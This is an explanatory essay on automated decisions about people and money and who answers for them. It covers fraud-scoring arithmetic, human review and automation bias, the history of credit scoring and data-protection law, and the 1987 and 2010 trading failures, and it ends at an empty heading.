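# Letting computers decide: what public reporting has shown about automated decisions and who answers for them

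## What it means to let a computer decide

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people and money that a clerk, official or manager would otherwise make, such as whether a bank lends, a benefit continues or a job applicant gets an interview. Organisations have worked this way for about seventy years, first with fixed calculations, later with statistics, and now also with AI systems that handle ordinary language. *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists the attractions as quicker decisions on large volumes of cases, less variation between decision-makers, and criteria that an organisation can audit and improve. It also lists risks, including that a fault such as out-of-date data can reach a great many people before anyone stops it.

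In the strict sense, an automated decision is one that takes effect without a person judging the individual case. In an invented example, Anna Reid, a part-time cleaner, receives housing benefit from a city council that runs a fraud-detection program on all its claimants every night. In March she changes employer and moves flat. The program uses her benefit file, the payroll reports that employers send to the tax office, and the council's address register. It adds 30 points because two employers reported wages for her in the same month, 25 because her address is new, and 20 because her bank account also appears on her mother's claim. The total, 75, is her score, a number that a system assigns to a person or case to rank or classify it. The council has set the threshold, the score above which a consequence follows, at 70. Overnight the program suspends her payment and prints a letter.

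Anna finds out when her rent payment fails. She appeals through an online form, which accepts payslips but has no field for explaining that one job ended on a Friday and the other began on the Monday. Five weeks later an officer opens the file, sees the two dates and restores the money, but Anna still has to pay the landlord's late fee.

She was a false positive, a case the system wrongly flags. A false negative is a case it wrongly passes, such as a landlord who claims for invented tenants but scores only 40. False positives can do damage even when someone eventually corrects them. Diakopoulos, in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, mentions a man in Boston who could not work until someone sorted out why a system had classed his driving licence as fraudulent.

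The council in the example is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make decisions. The vendor is the organisation that built it. Both contributed to what happened to Anna. The vendor may have chosen the points and the council chose the threshold, so each can blame the other. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong, and bear the consequences. The council still has this duty when it buys the software. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) addresses organisations that deploy a vendor's tool as well as those that built their own.

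### The decisions that organisations hand over

Benefit fraud is one of many areas where automated decisions are used. Most rows of the table below match areas that the ICO tells organisations to consider when judging whether a decision has a serious effect on someone (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026).

| Kind of decision | What the machine decides | What a mistake costs the person affected |
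|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whether to lend, how much and at what price | No loan, or a dearer one |
| Benefits | Whether a claimant qualifies, and for how much | Money for rent and food |
| Fraud checks | Which claims or accounts to stop or investigate | A frozen account, a debt demand, an accusation |
| Bail | How likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend | Time in jail before trial |
| Exam grades | The final mark | A university place |
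| Hiring and firing | Which applicants go forward, which workers stay | A job, often with no reason given |
| Medical coverage | Whether an insurer pays for a treatment, and for how long | Delayed care, or the bill for it |
| Trading | What to buy or sell, when and at what price | Losses that can mount within minutes |
| Customer service | Which answer, refund or account action a customer gets | Wrong advice, a refused refund, a locked account |

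The rows differ in how much the computer decides. Software can refuse an online credit application outright, whereas a bail score normally goes to a judge, who makes the decision. They also differ in who gets hurt. Claimants bear the losses when a benefits program goes wrong, while the losses from a faulty trading program fall mostly on the firm that runs it, which gives the firm a strong reason to switch it off.

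### Where the points come from

Anna's 30 points for overlapping employers might be a rule somebody at the council wrote down. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on machine learning and fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat translating such rules into software as a form of automation with its own dangers. It makes decisions consistent, because the program applies the same rule every time. But programmers can misread the policy, and where it is vague they may fill the gap themselves and so make policy without authority. The software can also take account only of facts its designers foresaw. The chapter gives the example of a system that decided who qualified for a state-provided carer and had a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee, which anyone reading the whole file would have noticed.

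The ICO's draft guidance would exclude the simplest of these systems. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it takes and the terminal refuses the others, the ICO regards the decision as the business's, not the machine's. That makes sense for a shop till, but it is harder to apply to a benefit rule with dozens of conditions, whose author never pictured a case like Anna's. A history of automated decisions that left out such rules would miss much of the harm.

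The 30 points could instead come from a statistical model fitted to past cases. The council would give a program records from several years of closed investigations, and the program would calculate which features were associated with fraud and how much weight to give each one. Some of these models copy earlier human judgments, as when software learns to grade essays from teachers' marks. Others predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay.

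One real argument for prediction is that it forces an organisation to state its aim, which committees often fail to do. Barocas and his co-authors cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, whose hand-written rules put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents. Helping those households seems closer to the policy's purpose, but the authorities rarely gave their reasons.

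The stated aim tends to be whatever the organisation already has data on, which can differ from what it wants to know. Police forces have records of arrests, so a model meant to predict crime predicts arrests. A health system in the United States wanted to find the patients who would gain most from extra care, but used a model that predicted their costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated the needs of black patients, because less money had been spent on their care than on that of equally sick white patients. Anna's council has the same difficulty, because its files record only the fraud that investigators found among the people they chose to investigate. Even the word "fraud" is doubtful here, since according to the legal scholar Gilman, most of what American agencies called welfare fraud before the pandemic came from honest mistakes with complicated rules or from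 theft by others, such as the agencies' own caseworkers. A model fitted to such records may therefore flag people who struggle to fill in forms correctly.

A model also bases its predictions about a person on what happened with similar people. Barocas and colleagues describe a defendant whom a system rates as likely to miss his court date because others like him missed theirs, though he fully intends to appear. This can happen even when the calculations are correct. More data about him might help, but the system would still group him with other people, because learning from past cases means treating new people like earlier ones.

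Introducing the *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes general-purpose AI as AI that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and translating. The council could give such a system Anna's whole file, with instructions in plain English, and ask whether to suspend her benefit. The system would not need a table of points or a set of past investigations. But it might not produce a score, which would leave an auditor with less to inspect, and a small change in the wording of the instructions could change its answer.

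An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in other software as well as answering. In Anna's case, an agent would stop the payment, send the letter and open the investigation file. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agentic products and cautions that its vocabulary can make software sound misleadingly human. The same caution applies when a company says that its agent "decided" something.

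### When a person signs off

Suppose the program still computes 75, but the payment now stops only when a council officer clicks a button. This is decision support, in which software gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. The officer's part is human review, a check of the machine's output by a person who can change the result. Adding the officer can change the council's legal duties, because Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires safeguards for serious decisions with "no meaningful human involvement".

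Whether anything changes for Anna depends on what the officer does before clicking. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should understand how the system works and where it fails, consider the data behind the output, and have the authority to change the result. The review should happen before the decision takes effect. Spot checks do not count, because they leave the other cases unreviewed. Having helped to design the system does not count either, because the designer never saw the individual case.

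Rubber-stamping is human review in which the person approves without examining the case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on the regulator's dealings with employers, illustrates it with recruitment software that labels applicants red, amber or green. A manager is trained to review every score but in practice reads the green applications, opens some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked to reject each applicant. The same manager, using the same software, can therefore exercise judgment over some applicants and none over others. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought they were using decision support, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise.

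Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments have found it in experienced professionals, including radiologists. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives some reasons other than laziness in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Reviewers may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data, or fear the consequences if they overrule it and it turns out to be right. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the rating. Some scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation". The EDPS does not class every recommendation system as an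 automated decision-maker, but it argues that where staff rely heavily on the recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is deciding and supervise it accordingly.

A reviewer who rarely disagrees with a system may still be checking its output properly. If the system is right 98 times in 100, a conscientious officer will agree with it nearly always. The ICO allowed for this in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarised the regulator's worry as being about reviewers who both routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the output. Judging whether constant agreement is justified requires knowing how often the system is right, and for rare events that figure can be surprisingly low.

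### Why most flags can be wrong

Say Anna's council has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1% commit fraud. The program flags 90% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest claimants.

There are 1,000 fraudsters, so the program flags 900 of them and misses 100. There are 99,000 honest claimants, and 5% of them is 4,950. The council therefore receives 5,850 flags, and the share that is correct is

900 ÷ (900 + 4,950) ≈ 15%.

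About 85 of every 100 flags fall on honest people, because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1. A small error rate among the honest claimants therefore produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudsters. In a group where 10% of claimants cheat, the same program would flag 9,000 fraudsters and 4,500 honest people, so two flags in three would be right. A vendor who quotes the program's success rate on a test file full of known fraudsters may be telling the truth and still give the council a badly wrong idea of what will happen.

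Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The program classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 claimants correctly, so the vendor can honestly advertise 95% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

People find this sort of problem difficult. In an experiment by Casscells and colleagues, described in an article in Communications of the ACM, only 18% of participants answered a question of this type correctly. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* works through a medical version in which 1,000 people take a test for a disease that one of them has, and 11 test positive.

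Suppose the council raises its threshold, and the program now flags 1% of honest claimants but only 60% of fraudsters. The number of honest people flagged falls from 4,950 to 990, about 38% of flags are now correct, and the number of fraudsters missed rises from 100 to 400. As Diakopoulos points out, tuning a classifier to make fewer errors of one kind produces more of the other, so whoever sets the balance is making a value judgment about whose interests count. In many organisations that person is probably an engineer or a contract manager who doesn't realise they are making one.

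At the original threshold, an officer who examined each file properly would reject about 85% of the flags, so one who clicks to confirm nearly all of them is not examining the files properly and is stopping the benefits of thousands of honest people.

The program can still be useful. The council would find nine-tenths of the fraud by checking fewer than 6% of its claimants, which is a good return if a flag leads to a phone call. With the same accuracy, the program would be a disaster if a flag suspended the rent money. Narayanan (2025) argues more generally, in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, that an algorithm's statistical properties have only a vague connection to what happens to people, and that judging the harm means looking at the organisation that uses it.

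### Who notices, who corrects, who pays

Whenever an automated decision goes wrong, it is worth asking who could have noticed the error, who could have corrected it, and who suffered the consequences.

A pattern of wrong flags is hard to notice. Each of the 4,950 honest claimants knows only that their own flag is wrong. The council holds all the files, but it learns of the errors one complaint at a time, from people its own software has just marked as suspected cheats. Only someone who gathers and compares many cases, such as an auditor, a court, a welfare adviser or a reporter, can see the pattern.

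Correcting an automated system takes authority as well as knowledge. The officer who restored Anna's benefit could fix her file but couldn't change the 30 points, which will count against the next person who changes jobs mid-month. The vendor could change the points, but Anna has no dealings with it. Barocas and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, observe that software divides responsibility among so many people that no one seems to have made the decision, and that people have a better chance of disputing a decision when they can identify who made it.

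Anna paid the late fee and went five weeks without her benefit. The council lost a few minutes of an officer's time. Unless its contract provided for penalties, the vendor lost nothing and so had little reason to look at the points again.

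## Credit scores, computer errors and the first legal limits, 1954 to 1996

Evidence for letting a formula decide predates most office computers. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book on two ways of forecasting what a person will do. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, an equation combines them. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* distinguishes the methods only by how they combine the facts. Both can start from the same file, which may include human impressions such as an interviewer's ratings.

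Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared formulas with experts. In all but one, the formula was at least as accurate. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 136 such comparisons in health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Meehl put the experts' wins lower, at no more than 5%, in a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In the many studies where the two were about equally accurate, the formula still had an advantage because it costs far less than a psychologist.

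A formula can predict better than an expert partly because it is consistent, while a loan officer may judge the same file differently on different days. Another reason is that a formula fitted to past outcomes gives each fact roughly the weight it deserves, while experts often never learn how their forecasts turned out. Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interview material, perhaps because a vivid conversation distracted them from duller facts that predict better.

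Meehl also described a case where a formula fails. If an equation predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the man has just broken his leg, the colleague should ignore the equation. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, he thought that mental health professionals rarely have information that clear, and so should rarely overrule a valid formula. But experts may believe they have such information more often than they do.

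*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found a less favourable result in medicine. In the limited research comparing rules for diagnosing a disease with doctors' judgment, the rules were rarely superior. Usually one method missed fewer sick patients and the other raised fewer false alarms. Even a formula that beats an expert isn't necessarily good, because the expert may be a poor forecaster too.

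### How a credit score worked

Lenders had little reason to wait for psychologists to settle the matter. Before scoring, a credit manager judged each applicant personally. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* reports that the manager could turn someone away on a suspicion of alcoholism, or because of race, sex or marital status. In the second half of the century, demand for credit grew too fast for managers to vet applicants this way. Fair, Isaac and Company, a California firm founded in 1956, began selling scoring systems to lenders in 1958.

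The following scorecard is invented, as is the applicant. Ruth Cole, recently divorced, applies for a department store's charge card in 1975.

| Characteristic | Points available | Ruth's points |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Owns 37, rents 15 | 15 |
| Time in present job | Over 5 years 35, 1 to 5 years 20, under 1 year 5 | 5 |
| Telephone at home | Yes 20, no 0 | 20 |
| Bank accounts | Checking and savings 30, one of them 15, none 0 | 30 |
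| Earlier credit | Repaid 40, no record 10, fell behind 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **80** |

The store's threshold is 100, so it refuses her.

To set the points, an analyst would sort several thousand old accounts into good and bad. Say that 950 of every 1,000 homeowners repaid, which is odds of 19 to 1, and 900 of every 1,000 tenants, which is 9 to 1. If every 20 points on the scorecard stand for a doubling of the odds, owning a home is worth

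20 × log₂(19 ÷ 9) ≈ 22 points

more than renting. In practice the analyst fits all the rows together. Homeowners also tend to have kept their jobs longer, and separate calculations would count the same steadiness twice.

The threshold depends on what the store earns from good accounts and loses on bad ones. If a good account earns $60 and a bad one costs $900, the store needs 15 good customers to cover each bad one. Suppose a score of 100 means odds of 15 to 1. Ruth scores 20 points lower, which halves her odds to 7.5 to 1, an 88% chance of repaying. Refusing her makes commercial sense, yet about 88 of every 100 people refused at her score would have repaid. The store never finds this out, because it has no repayment records for people it refused. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues later faced the same gap in bail records, which don't show what jailed defendants would have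 done if released.

Ruth has no credit record because the family's accounts were in her husband's name. If the store had counted the bills she helped to pay, she would have scored 110. The scorecard has no row for sex or marital status, but she still loses points because of how lenders used to treat wives.

### How refused applicants won the right to a reason

President Ford signed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on 28 October 1974, as American Heritage's *Women Finally Get Full Credit* records. As first passed, the Act banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Jennifer Chien of Consumer Reports told Marketplace (2024) that it also moved lenders more quickly toward modern scoring, which in theory is more objective. A store accused of bias could produce a scorecard instead of relying on a credit manager's opinion.

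Congress widened the Act in 1976 to cover race, religion, age and other characteristics, and gave formulas a legal advantage over a manager's personal judgment. According to a White House file on the bill in the Ford Library (1976), a lender could consider age only if it used an "empirically based, statistically sound scoring system" that did not mark older people down.

Time's *Women Move Toward Credit Equality* reports that the September 1975 draft of the first rules left out the right to be told why credit was refused, and that the final version restored it after women protested. From 31 January 1976, a lender who refused credit had to explain why if the applicant asked. Congress then put the right into the Act itself. Under Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act, the lender must give specific reasons, and "you failed to reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough.

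A points system makes these reasons easy to produce. One simple method is to subtract Ruth's points from the maximum in each row. She lost 30 for her job, 30 for her missing credit record and 22 for renting, so the letter would list the first two and perhaps the third. She could then offer proof of the bills she had paid, but she could not use the letter to argue that eight months in a job shouldn't count against any applicant.

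In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, published in the Harvard Business Review, Capon (1978) argued that a points system could be objective and still let lenders discriminate arbitrarily. In 1979 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on "credit card redlining", in which lenders counted an applicant's neighbourhood against them. Weinberg (2024), in *Computers, Credit, and Human Dignity*, describes critics who thought such scoring took away applicants' agency, reinforced social hierarchy and offended human dignity. By the early 1990s lenders had replaced it with scores based on credit history and related financial information. Weinberg attributes the change to economics, not public policy, so the critics' argument, though good, seems to have had little to do with it.

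### "Computer error" in the newspapers

Most newspaper stories about computers and money covered more ordinary matters than scorecards. *Computer's Error* (1968), a report of about a hundred words in New Zealand's The Press, described a man whose wool statement was wrong. He said he knew wool prices were low, "but not as low as that". The firm corrected the mistake at once, and the paper treated it as a joke.

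*For Really Fouling Things Up, a Bilingual Computer Is Best*, a humorous 1970 column in the Los Angeles Times, describes a billing dispute that lasted for months. After the columnist moved from Mexico City to Los Angeles, his credit card company kept billing him from both cities. He had a cancelled cheque for $239.33 that the company had not credited to his account. Letters and calls produced promises, then a three-cent credit, then a bill for $409.63 from Los Angeles and another for about $302 from Mexico. The American bill came with a threat that the sheriff would seize his property, and the Mexican bill came with a form inviting him to recommend the card to friends.

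In 1977 Stars and Stripes told a similar story about an American Express customer who had written to office after office and finally to the company's president. Two days after the president's office thanked him for his letter, he received another wrong bill. The paper recalled that complaints about credit companies had swamped Congress before it passed billing laws. One of these, the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, gives lenders 30 days to acknowledge a written dispute and at most 90 to resolve it.

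These articles are funny and show how the problem affected people, but they describe one customer at a time and blame the computer. Mary Perot Nichols (1963) wrote a more useful article for the Village Voice, *The Little Machine That Couldn't*, which followed a housing complaint through New York's Buildings Department. The department had bought an IBM machine to process complaints. After 17 to 21 days the machine printed a form for the tenant, who had to wait 30 days and post it back if the landlord had done nothing. The machine took another week to order an inspection, and the order then sat for 25 days because there were too few inspectors. The whole process took about 82 days. The buildings commissioner conceded the delays and blamed his budget. Nichols's informants also noticed that the procedure relied on tenants being able to read English, so those who couldn't may never have got an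 inspection.

### The 1973 report

A federal advisory committee better explained why the bills were wrong. The US Department of Health, Education and Welfare had asked lawyers, managers, state legislators and computer specialists to study automated records, and they heard more than 100 witnesses. Their 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, blamed incentives. An organisation that had paid for a computer, its programs and the conversion of its files wanted to run as much work through it as possible and save money on everything else. As a result, customers got wrong bills and unjustified demands. Staff also usually couldn't add an awkward fact to a computer record the way a clerk could write one in the margin of a paper file.

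The committee also showed how easier checking creates more false matches. The National Driver Register held the names of people whose licences a state had withdrawn. States had once checked only suspicious applicants, but when the Register made checking easy, most sent in every application. Each day its computer found about 5,000 possible matches, which staff cut to 500 probable ones. Roughly a quarter of those were wrong, so 125 people a day might have to prove that they had never lost a licence. States were supposed to treat a match only as a reason to inquire further, but at least one put the whole burden of proof on the applicant.

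The committee proposed a code built on five principles. No system of personal records should be secret. People should be able to find out what their record contains and how an organisation uses it, stop uses they haven't agreed to, and correct mistakes. The organisation should make sure the data are reliable enough for their purpose. According to The IT Law Wiki, these principles shaped the Privacy Act of 1974 and later international guidelines. The committee had wanted its code to cover all automated systems holding personal data, with criminal penalties, but the Privacy Act covered federal agencies and left out stores and banks. The principles also deal more with records than with the decisions based on them. Everything on Ruth Cole's application was true, so a right to correct it would have done little for her.

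### France and the 1995 directive

In March 1974 Philippe Boucher revealed in Le Monde that the French government was planning to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a commission and then to the data protection law of 6 January 1978, which regulated automated decisions as well as records.

Article 2 of that law covered decisions that involve assessing someone's behaviour. A court could not base such a decision on automated processing that produced a profile of the person. A ministry or a company could use a profile, but not as the only basis. Article 3 gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning as well as the information behind automated results used against them, which went further than Ruth's letter.

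Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 data protection directive spread a version of this across the member states. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. A lender could still approve a loan automatically, since the applicant got what he asked for, or refuse one automatically if it had suitable safeguards, such as letting him put his point of view. National laws could authorise further uses with their own safeguards.

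The directive thus adopted the weaker French rule, which included the word "solely", and dropped the flat ban for courts. A company could try to avoid Article 15 by having an employee approve each result. Article 22 of the later GDPR has the same weakness.

### Should some decisions stay with people?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had served on the HEW committee, thought the lawmakers' usual questions were incomplete. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. His colleague John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked him what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and McCarthy's own answer was "nothing".

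Weizenbaum replied in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that this was the wrong question. He argued that a computer might one day produce the same rulings as a judge, but it would not have lived a human life, and what it "knew" about people would always be alien to them. In his view, judging a person or treating a patient requires the respect and understanding that one person owes another, so we ought not to give such work to computers, however well they perform.

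The philosopher James Moor answered in 1979, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, that competence is mostly an empirical matter. If a computer has a better record than people at a kind of decision, we may have good reason to use it, though people should keep the choice of basic goals and values. Meehl's results strengthen this reply. If a formula makes fewer mistakes about who will reoffend, refusing to use it means that more people stay in prison needlessly or more become victims of crime. Weizenbaum's argument has to be strong enough to justify that harm. It probably isn't for a store card, but the case is closer for a prison sentence, because a defendant may reasonably want to answer to someone who can understand what he says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises a further worry that people who hand over decisions, even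 to an accurate computer, may become less able to understand and meet their own responsibilities.

A blunter version of the argument circulates widely as an IBM training slide from 1979. It says "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. The evidence for its origin is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author had found the page among their father's work papers and later confirmed that it came from internal training in 1979. A flood destroyed the page in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The slide may well be genuine, but it isn't good evidence of IBM's policy. Its reasoning also has a gap, because a manager who hands a decision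 to a computer can still be held accountable for doing so.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) explains why that manager so often doesn't answer. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote with Cooper, Moss and others, sets out how each of her four barriers to accountability interferes with assigning blame in this way.

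When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell who caused the harm it does, a problem Nissenbaum called "many hands". Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed to how it was built and used.

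Bugs make it harder to see who is at fault, because it is tempting to treat each one as bad luck. Programmers know that any large program contains errors, but a particular error may still have been avoidable. Ordinary testing might have caught it, or the company might have skipped a safeguard to save money.

Blaming the computer puts the fault on something that cannot answer for it. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Millions of AT&T Bills in Error; Computer Blamed* reported that the telephone company had billed up to two million customers for payments they had already made, and had sent some accounts to collection agencies. A new computer system caused the errors, but people at AT&T had decided to introduce it, and people had decided how quickly an unpaid bill should go to a collector. The company's spokeswoman did apologise, and the scapegoating of the computer was mostly in the headline.

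The last barrier, ownership without liability, blocks accountability even when everyone knows who was at fault. Software companies claimed full rights over their products but sold them under licences that disclaimed responsibility for what the products did. Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for consumer software and for software with a large effect on society, so that the producer would pay for harm from a defect even if nobody could prove carelessness. The rule might drive smaller firms out of the market, since all complex software has defects, but carmakers have stayed in business under the same rule in most American states.

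## Automated trading failures, 1987 to 2013

A trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before the people in charge work out what it is doing, whereas someone who gets a wrong telephone bill has weeks to dispute it. The failures on American markets in 1987, 2010 and 2012 are unusually well documented because exchanges keep timed records of trades, which let investigators reconstruct events minute by minute.

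### Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies' shares, fell 22.6%. The largest one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. President Reagan asked a group led by Nicholas Brady, a former senator, to investigate. Much of the group's report, the Report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), is about a strategy called portfolio insurance.

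Portfolio insurance was a computer-based formula that set how much a pension fund or other large investor should hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. Despite the name, nobody promised to compensate the investor for losses. The fund sold shares as prices fell and bought them as prices rose. If a fund had $100 million in shares and the market fell 10%, a typical formula would require it to sell more than a fifth of the portfolio, so that it had less to lose if prices kept falling.

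This can work well for one fund, but by October 1987 between $60 billion and $90 billion was managed with such formulas, and falling prices triggered sales under all of them at once. Most of the funds sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares. Their selling pushed the price of futures below that of the shares. Index arbitrageurs, traders who profit from such gaps, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, so share prices fell too. The lower prices then triggered more selling under the formulas.

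The formulas did not account for whether anyone wanted to buy. Each fund assumed it could sell quickly because it could on ordinary days. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity". Pension funds that adopted the strategy had typically put more money into shares during the boom because they expected the formula to get them out in time.

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a worse trade deficit than investors expected and congressmen proposed a tax change that would discourage takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. The formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by then, but less than $4 billion had taken place. Other traders could guess how much selling was still to come, and some sold first. On Monday portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of that market's volume excluding trades by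 market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. Three of the insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly, about a tenth of sales on the New York Stock Exchange.

People still had some say in portfolio insurance trades. One client changed its approach on Monday morning and began selling shares as well as futures, in 13 batches of almost $100 million, before it stopped at about 2 p.m. Another had followed its adviser's instructions exactly since Wednesday, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares. Portfolio insurance therefore often left the formal decision to the client, but a client who simply followed the formula added no judgment of its own. Together, the insurers sold only a small fraction of what their formulas called for on Monday, so a fully automatic version might well have been worse.

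The task force concluded that portfolio insurance had played a prominent part in making the fall so steep, though it had not started the fall. It also blamed a few mutual funds that were selling to repay departing customers, and the traders who anticipated both kinds of selling. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that a few large institutions, not millions of small investors, had caused the panic.

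Other official bodies were less sure. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, examined the same trading and doubted the idea of a downward spiral. It argued that the spiral could explain at most a brief adjustment between futures and share prices, and that this adjustment resulted from the general fall in prices and was not its cause (CFTC 1988). In *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), the GAO, Congress's auditor, blamed a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors.

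The events of Tuesday 20 October give the task force some support. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in index futures, which kept most portfolio insurers from trading, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Prices would move this way if the formulas' selling was driving them down, but too much else was happening that day for this to prove it.

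### Planned halts and accidental ones

The task force recommended "circuit breakers", rules fixed in advance for halting trading when prices move too far. A halt gives firms time to settle what they owe each other, and gives buyers who don't follow formulas time to decide what shares are worth. The rules also make a strategy like portfolio insurance less tempting, because investors know beforehand that they may not be able to sell everything in an afternoon.

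Halts can also trap people who need to sell. The task force replied that a violent market stops anyway, when telephones jam, order systems overload and dealers don't answer, and that a planned stop is better. But a halt in one market can harm another. On the Tuesday, the New York Stock Exchange barred brokers from using its automated order system for index arbitrage on their own account. Arbitrageurs had been among the main buyers of futures, and without them futures fell further. The task force therefore wanted a single agency to coordinate halts across markets.

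Traders generally thought the proposals too radical, according to the Associated Press article *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). Later that month, an article in the Los Angeles Times called them "notably mild".

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American markets adopted market-wide circuit breakers, but none was triggered on 6 May 2010, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes. That afternoon, share indices that were already down more than 4% on worries about European debt fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces most of the official report's summary, along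 with New York Times coverage.

At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, a type of index future, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a fall. The program it used was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the target for the next would be 4,500, even if the price had collapsed. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

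The rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers, which is often reasonable. On 6 May the likely buyers of the first contracts were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling what they had bought, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

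At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased somewhat, buyers returned, and prices steadied and began to rise. The program kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold a large part of its contracts while prices were recovering.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had programs that paused when prices moved too sharply, so that a person could check the situation. These people did not know whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, or whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms cut back their trading or withdrew. Each firm's caution was sensible, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers posted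 only because the rules required a quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

Many of the sellers were small investors who had left standing orders to sell if a price dropped. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price, more than 20,000 trades. This quickly reversed the most extreme trades without requiring investors to prove an error, but it did not help anyone whose shares had sold at half price.

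### Who caused it?

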